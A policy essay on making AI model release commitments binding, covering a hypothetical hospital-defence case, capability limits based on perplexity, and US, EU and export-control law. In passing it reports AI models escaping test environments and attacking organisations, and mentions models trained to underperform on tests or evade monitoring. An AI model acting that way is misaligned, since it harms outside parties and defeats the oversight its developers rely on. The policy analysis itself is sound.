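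| 17 December | The authority publishes the number of flaws fixed and the attacks it knows of. | For the next model, it will send technicians on the first day. |

Most of the commitment's terms would follow from the results in the report of 7 April. Attackers broke into 20 per cent of the copied networks when both sides used older models, 40 per cent when both had Heron, and 10 per cent when only the defenders had it. Immediate release to everyone would have doubled the attackers' success rate, while release to defenders alone halved it.

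Giving the first six makers Heron on 8 March was risky, because nobody had finished testing it. But they could use it only on their own software, under supervision, and early access gave them 101 days with it before the public release. They would have had 71 if they had waited for the testers to finish, as in the sequence of the June 2026 executive order.

The check on 19 May shows why counting patches isn't enough. The makers had fixed 60 per cent of the flaws, but each fix was installed on only half of the computers, so hospitals had about 30 per cent of the protection they needed. By 17 June, the makers had fixed 85 per cent of the flaws and each fix was on 70 per cent of the computers, which raised the protection to about 60 per cent.

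So the authority allowed Heron's public release with 40 per cent of the work still undone, and some officials would surely have objected. The case for release is that attackers could already download a model nearly as good. Restricting Heron for two more weeks would have kept a small advantage from them, while hospitals and security firms outside the programme kept working with weaker tools. An official who thought the lead of seven would matter much in practice could reasonably have waited until 30 June, but the agreement would have required them to publish that argument.

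Alder released Heron 47 days later than it wanted. It could have appealed on 7 April. If the testers had reported nothing by that date, the 60 firms would have got Heron anyway, and the public would have got it on 30 June.

The example also shows a weakness in the coverage rule. Heron's lead has fallen to seven, so it no longer counts as a covered model and Alder could publish its weights. Someone might then build better tools for Heron and restore its lead, and nobody could withdraw the weights. The agreement would need a smaller margin for open weights, or none at all. The scheme also relies on one exploit test, and a developer could train a model to do badly on it to escape coverage. The testers would have to keep their own tasks secret and change them often.

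### Limits on how capable a model may be

In late November 2026 the heads of OpenAI, chief executive Sam Altman and Brockman, proposed a different kind of commitment in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for "evolving limits" on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman said they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control to it.

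As a measure they suggest perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward a week earlier. Language models first learn by predicting text, a stage called pretraining. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the correct i-th piece of text, and N is the number of pieces. A model that always gave the correct next piece a probability of 25 per cent would have a perplexity of 4, as though it were guessing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better predictions. The expression inside the brackets, including the minus sign, is the pretraining loss, so a limit on either perplexity or loss also limits the other.

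*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) summarises Pachocki's plan, under which developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

OpenAI's proposal lacks most of the terms that a release commitment needs. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that it doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, his commentary on OpenAI's post, dismisses the proposal as "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits." That is a little harsh, because OpenAI published its own perplexity figures, from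 which competitors can see how far it has got, and reports that when an agent got out of a training environment in September, it stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanks the company for the figures and considers perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures.

Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss figures and three objections. The most concrete is that pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns afterwards in reinforcement learning, when it practises tasks such as coding and is rewarded for success. According to 凤凰网, he cited OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, which had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on an Anthropic index of overall ability. He also cited GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower ability score, 137 against 149,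 so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

He also thinks developers could easily cheat by changing the training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. If a limit applied only to pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that behave in ways people didn't intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

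Kaplan would therefore also track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. His examples make a convincing case against using loss alone. But the extra measures are harder to standardise, and companies could cheat on some of them too, for instance by making a model underperform on the tests.

Even a perfect measure of capability would not be enough to decide who should get a model. In the hospital example at the start, a limit on capability could have blocked the stronger model, which helped defenders, and let through the weaker one, which helped attackers. Such a limit also applies equally to a model that only hospitals' software makers can use and one that anybody can download.

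A limit on how capable a model may be addresses the danger that the model escapes its developer's control. This danger begins before any release, and a judgement of the offence-defence balance leaves it out. Altman, Brockman and Kaplan are mainly worried about this danger. A government could reasonably want both a promise about how capable a model a developer may build and a promise about who may use it.

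Software makers could use a new model to look for flaws while its developer waits to use it for research. Amodei wants a law that makes developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new model to build an even stronger one, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own, as Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*. If software makers got the model on the first day, a 90-day wait would give them almost 13 weeks to find and fix flaws.

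## What could make release commitments binding?

The invented developer Alder kept its promise, but a real developer would be under pressure to break it. Suppose two companies have equally good models and have both promised to wait 12 weeks while defenders prepare. If both keep the promise, each earns $480 million from its model. If both break it, each earns $500 million. If only one breaks it, that company signs up customers while the other waits, and earns $800 million to the other's $150 million.

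If both companies wait, each loses $20 million. But a company that trusts its rival to wait can gain $320 million by releasing early, and a company that doesn't trust its rival expects to lose $350 million by waiting. A rule that binds both would therefore cost each company far less than keeping a promise that its rival breaks. To deter early release, the rule has to impose a penalty of more than $320 million, or $640 million if the company has an even chance of avoiding the penalty.

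A company can also rewrite a voluntary promise instead of breaking it. Anthropic rewrote its safety framework in February 2026, and OpenAI's framework lets it relax its safeguards in response to a less careful rival. Such changes may be sensible, but hospitals that relied on the old promise have no say in them. Rivals can't easily solve this among themselves, because competition law generally restricts agreements about when to launch products. It would therefore fall to governments to make release commitments binding.

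### Contracts and purchases

A contract is the quickest option because it needs no new law. The government could offer fast testing, a large order or payment for early access, and the developer would promise defenders a head start in return. If the developer broke the contract, the government could cancel the order and claim damages.

The damages would be hard to prove, since nobody can say exactly what an early release cost the country's hospitals, so the two sides could fix a sum in advance. American courts generally enforce such sums if they are reasonable estimates of the loss, but not if they are punishments, and a figure above $320 million might look like a punishment. A hospital that suffered an attack normally couldn't sue unless the contract gave it that right.

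Purchasing power also works only on companies that want the business. A company won't give up $320 million to keep a $100 million order. And officials can use the same pressure for purposes unrelated to safety, which is a real concern after the administration's legal fight with Anthropic.

### Laws that hold a company to its own policy

Transparency laws penalise companies for breaking promises they have already made. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. Breaking the framework can cost a developer up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from January 2027, with fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The bill that New York's legislature first passed would also have banned releasing models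 that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law left out this ban.

These fines are tiny compared with the gain from an early release. The laws also let companies choose their own thresholds and change them, as long as they publish the change. So the laws make it harder for a company to break a promise quietly, but it can still abandon the promise openly.

When OpenAI prepared Astra for release, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had followed its own rule about halting development. California's attorney general could now take a question like that to court, and the answer might depend on which of OpenAI's two documents counts as its framework under the law.

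SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ training operations as President Biden's 2023 order, so the duty to report on each new model may not apply to most of the Claude models released in 2026. Neither state's law requires a developer to estimate how much a model would help defenders.

Companies could challenge such laws on the grounds that they force companies to speak. Courts used to be lenient towards rules that make businesses disclose facts, but LawAI, a research institute, explains that this has become less certain since 2018, when the Supreme Court struck down a California law requiring disclosures from crisis pregnancy centres. A reporting duty's chances of surviving a challenge can now vary widely, depending on whether a judge treats it as commercial speech and which test the judge then applies.

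### The European Union's powers

The European Union's AI Act goes further by letting officials intervene in a release. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. According to the European Parliament research service's *AI Act* (2025), the law will take full effect only in 2028.

*Article 92* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a model if the company's documents are insufficient or if the office wants to investigate a "systemic risk", roughly a danger large enough to affect the EU as a whole. The office can bring in independent experts and ask for access to the model, including its source code. Under *Article 93*, the Commission can then ask the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

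A company that ignores such a request can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher (the European Commission's *Article 101*). Companies can also be fined for refusing access to a model or supplying misleading information (ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*).

The maximum fine, three per cent of a year's turnover, is about 11 days of sales. In the example of the two rivals, the fine would exceed the $320 million gain only for a company with a turnover above $10.7 billion, even if the Commission were certain to impose the maximum. Losing access to the European market would hurt most companies much more.

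A paragraph in Article 93 is probably the most useful part of the EU AI Act for making release commitments binding. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office can start a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company then offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission may make them binding by a formal decision. A promise to give hospital software makers a model 60 days before its public release could plausibly qualify. Once the promise was binding, the company couldn't change it on its own and would presumably face a fine for breaking it.

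The Act also has a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, write a safety framework and give the AI Office a report on each of their most powerful models around the time of release. Meta refused to sign, but the duties in the Act itself still apply to it.

None of these duties requires a company to estimate the benefits to defenders. The Act defines systemic risk by a model's negative effects, so a company has to show that it has reduced the harm, but not that software makers got the model early enough to fix anything.

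This omission could lead to a bad decision, because the Commission can restrict a model only in the European market. If it blocked a strong hacking model that people elsewhere could still use, European hospitals would lose the tool, while a gang outside the Union could keep using it to attack them. A Europe-only restriction makes more sense if it is meant to get the company to negotiate, or if the developer has released the model nowhere else.

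### Does the Act cover tests before release?

The first dispute over these powers concerns models that escaped during testing. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during a test and attacked three organisations. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

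*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) points out that it is unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing, so some lawyers think the Commission has no power over them. But Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could show a failure to assess risks properly during internal research.

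A related question is whether a model that the company uses only internally counts as being on the market. OpenAI's technical report found that an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may cover such models.

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives this view some support. Under this guidance, a model counts as being on the market if its developer builds it into a system that is in service. The exception for purely internal uses doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. However, a model that the developer is still testing may not be part of such a system yet.

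If the research exemption covers everything before release, the Commission can't require a company to give software makers early access while it is still testing its model. The Commission would have to wait until the model was on the market, when attackers might have it too, so defenders could lose their head start. Supplying the model to vetted European firms, even for free, would probably count as putting it on the market, so a developer should finish its risk assessment before giving them access.

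### Approval laws in the United States

No federal law requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. Two relevant bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, are before Congress. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes them first.

California came closer to making release commitments binding in 2024 with SB 1047. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* explains that the bill would have required developers either to certify that they had reasonably excluded the possibility of certain extremely hazardous capabilities or to take precautions against people using them. The governor vetoed the bill.

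*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how an American approval law could survive in court, using the laws for aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors as models. A reactor's builder, for example, needs one permission to build it and another to run it. A similar law for AI could require separate approvals to train a model, offer it through the company's servers and publish its weights.

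They conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law first. Under the "major questions" doctrine, courts expect a clear statement from Congress before an agency claims power over a matter of great economic or political importance. Approving the most valuable products of several of the country's largest companies would probably count as such a matter. The executive order of June 2026 can't substitute for a law, since it expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

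The case for letting agencies act under existing laws is that Congress wrote the export and emergency laws broadly because it couldn't foresee every danger, and that courts have often given presidents more freedom on national security than on domestic business. Mark and Scher accept that emergency powers might cover dangerous AI in a true emergency. The case is much stronger for a short order against one model than for permanent rules covering a whole industry. The dispute over Fable 5 might have shown how far the export laws reach, but the government withdrew its controls a week after the lawsuit.

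A new law would solve the problem of authority, but Mark and Scher warn that ordinary federal rulemaking may be too slow for AI. Congress could write testing deadlines and the terms of early access into the law itself, and leave the agency to update only the tests.

### Are model weights speech?

Even a clear law must comply with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. A law that stopped a company from publishing model weights would be the hardest to defend in court.

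The closest precedent comes from the 1990s, when US law required a licence to export encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as an academic project, argued that the requirement restricted his speech. A district court agreed that his code was speech. As Mark and Scher describe, the appeals court distinguished source code, which people write and read, from object code, which instructs a machine. The Supreme Court never heard the case, so the ruling doesn't bind other courts.

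Model weights look more like object code than source code. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights work mainly as instructions for machines, while programmers use source code to express ideas to one another. The Lawfare article on SB 1047 adds that no human writes the weights, and that leading experts needed months to begin to understand a medium-sized model's weights. Someone who publishes these billions of numbers is unlikely to be trying to convey a message with them.

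Opponents reply that a language model differs from ordinary software because its function is to produce language. Lawfare has also published this argument, which describes language models as "pure speech". *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) relies on the principles that Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source, and that AI companies make protected editorial choices when they select training data and decide how a model should behave.

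The law professor Peter Salib takes a position between these. He argues that a model's outputs are not protected speech, because no protected speaker is communicating through them. But he thinks the First Amendment still gives weaker protection to tools that help people speak or listen, such as loudspeakers.

The editorial argument is strong against a law that dictates what a chatbot says about politics, but much weaker against a law that applies when a model can break into a company network, because a developer expresses no opinion by giving its model that ability. But exploits and instructions for making a virus are also text, so Mark and Scher expect that a court might treat some safety tests as restrictions on content.

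In that case the government would have to pass "strict scrutiny" by showing that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. If the court saw the law as regulating what software does, it would probably apply "intermediate scrutiny", which requires only a substantial connection to an important interest. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups in peaceful dispute resolution, without proof that the groups were about to attack. Mark and Scher think this ruling could help defend a law against AI models that assist with biological weapons.

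Evidence about the offence-defence balance could decide whether the government can justify restricting a model's release. A 12-week delay while software makers fix flaws is less restrictive than a permanent ban, and the government could justify it by showing how many flaws they fix in that time. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, the government would struggle to show that its restriction protects anybody. A law that ended restrictions once such a model was available to download would be easier to defend.

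Whatever the courts decide about weights, a licensing system can include protections for speech from the start, as Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends. Mark and Scher list four that courts have required of licensing systems that affect speech:

- clear standards for approving or refusing
- a prompt decision
- a right to go to court
- a duty on the government to justify a refusal

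Developers would want much the same terms for commercial reasons. The current American framework would do badly on the first if the government made it compulsory, because its threshold and rules are secret.

*The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that recent rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. Rules for models that stay on a company's servers seem legally safer, because the company sells a service without publishing the model.

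### Export controls

Export controls are the only binding instrument the US government has used on a model's release. They let the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends certain technology abroad or shares it with foreigners in the United States. The department's use of this power took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market in June 2026.

Export controls are a poor tool for giving defenders a head start because they restrict access by nationality. An American criminal needs no licence, while a Finnish company that makes hospital software does. A licence could list approved foreign defenders, but officials would have to build that list under a law meant for a different purpose.

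Export controls also create an awkward incentive to publish model weights. According to *The Open Weight Paradox*, US export rules exempt published weights. A company that keeps a model on its own servers, where it can block misuse, might therefore need a licence that it could avoid by publishing the weights.

Congress could end the exemption, but that would raise the free-speech question again. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after a model is published only if they target the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are an obvious candidate because a large model needs many of them, though a gang could still run such a model on computers rented under a false name.

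### Developers who sign nothing

Even if every American and European developer accepted binding terms, others could still publish equally dangerous models. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) describes the Chinese company Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, which even sceptical observers rated roughly on par with leading models. Two years earlier, the NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, had warned in *Policy Approaches* that restricting American model weights would not remove the risks if other capable countries didn't do the same.

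China may regulate its own developers. In November 2026 its economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as 凤凰网 reported. Such a law could affect the publication of weights more than any American law, but it is too early to know whether it will restrict publication.

The United States could instead ban the domestic use of Chinese models. Masnick (2026) describes an open letter, organised by Nvidia, opposing limits that the administration had considered placing on open-weight models. OpenAI and Google signed it after some hesitation, but Anthropic did not.

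A ban on Chinese open-weight models might survive in court. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the video app TikTok or lose access to American platforms, according to The Nation (2025). But a ban on models would be harder to enforce, because TikTok depended on app stores and a central service, whereas anyone can copy a model's weights. Criminals would ignore the ban, while law-abiding defenders would lose tools such as GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face needed when American models refused to help. A ban could reduce dependence on China, but it would probably shift the balance towards attackers.

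The TikTok law also restricted a publicly visible product, whereas enforcing a ban on weights that people run on their own computers would require much more intrusive checks. And once a rival has published a model, suppressing another copy achieves little. In 1979 a judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

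### Commitments that work without rivals

When some developers refuse to join a commitment, its value depends on how much lasting protection it produces. Suppose a developer promises to hold a model back for 26 weeks, and a foreign rival publishes an equally strong one after eight. The remaining 18 weeks of delay protect hardly anyone. But if software makers used the developer's model during the first eight weeks to fix 120 flaws, users who install the updates stay protected from those flaws whoever releases a model next.

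| Commitment | Value if rivals don't join |
|---|---|
| Report the flaws a model finds to software makers | Nearly all of it, because the fixes protect against every attacker's model |
| Give software makers the model before the public | High, until attackers get a similar model |
| Let the government test the model | High, because the results also show what rivals' models may soon do |
| Block misuse on the company's own servers | Falls as open-weight models catch up |
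| Hold the model back from the public for many months | Low once a rival releases a similar model |
| Limit how capable a model may be | Low, unless rivals are far behind |

Early warning can become more useful when rivals refuse to hold back. A developer that sees a new hacking ability first can tell power companies and hospitals what attackers may have within months. A government could make such warnings mandatory straight away, because they place little burden on the developer and don't depend on agreement with China.

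Long delays should depend on who else has agreed to them. A developer could promise to wait 12 weeks if all the other leading Western developers sign the same terms, and four weeks otherwise. The government would collect the signatures and bring the longer delay into force only once it had them all, much as some treaties take effect only after enough countries ratify them. In the example of the two rivals, each would then risk $20 million instead of $350 million by signing up to the longer wait. The four-week promise would still carry some risk, so it would need its own penalty.
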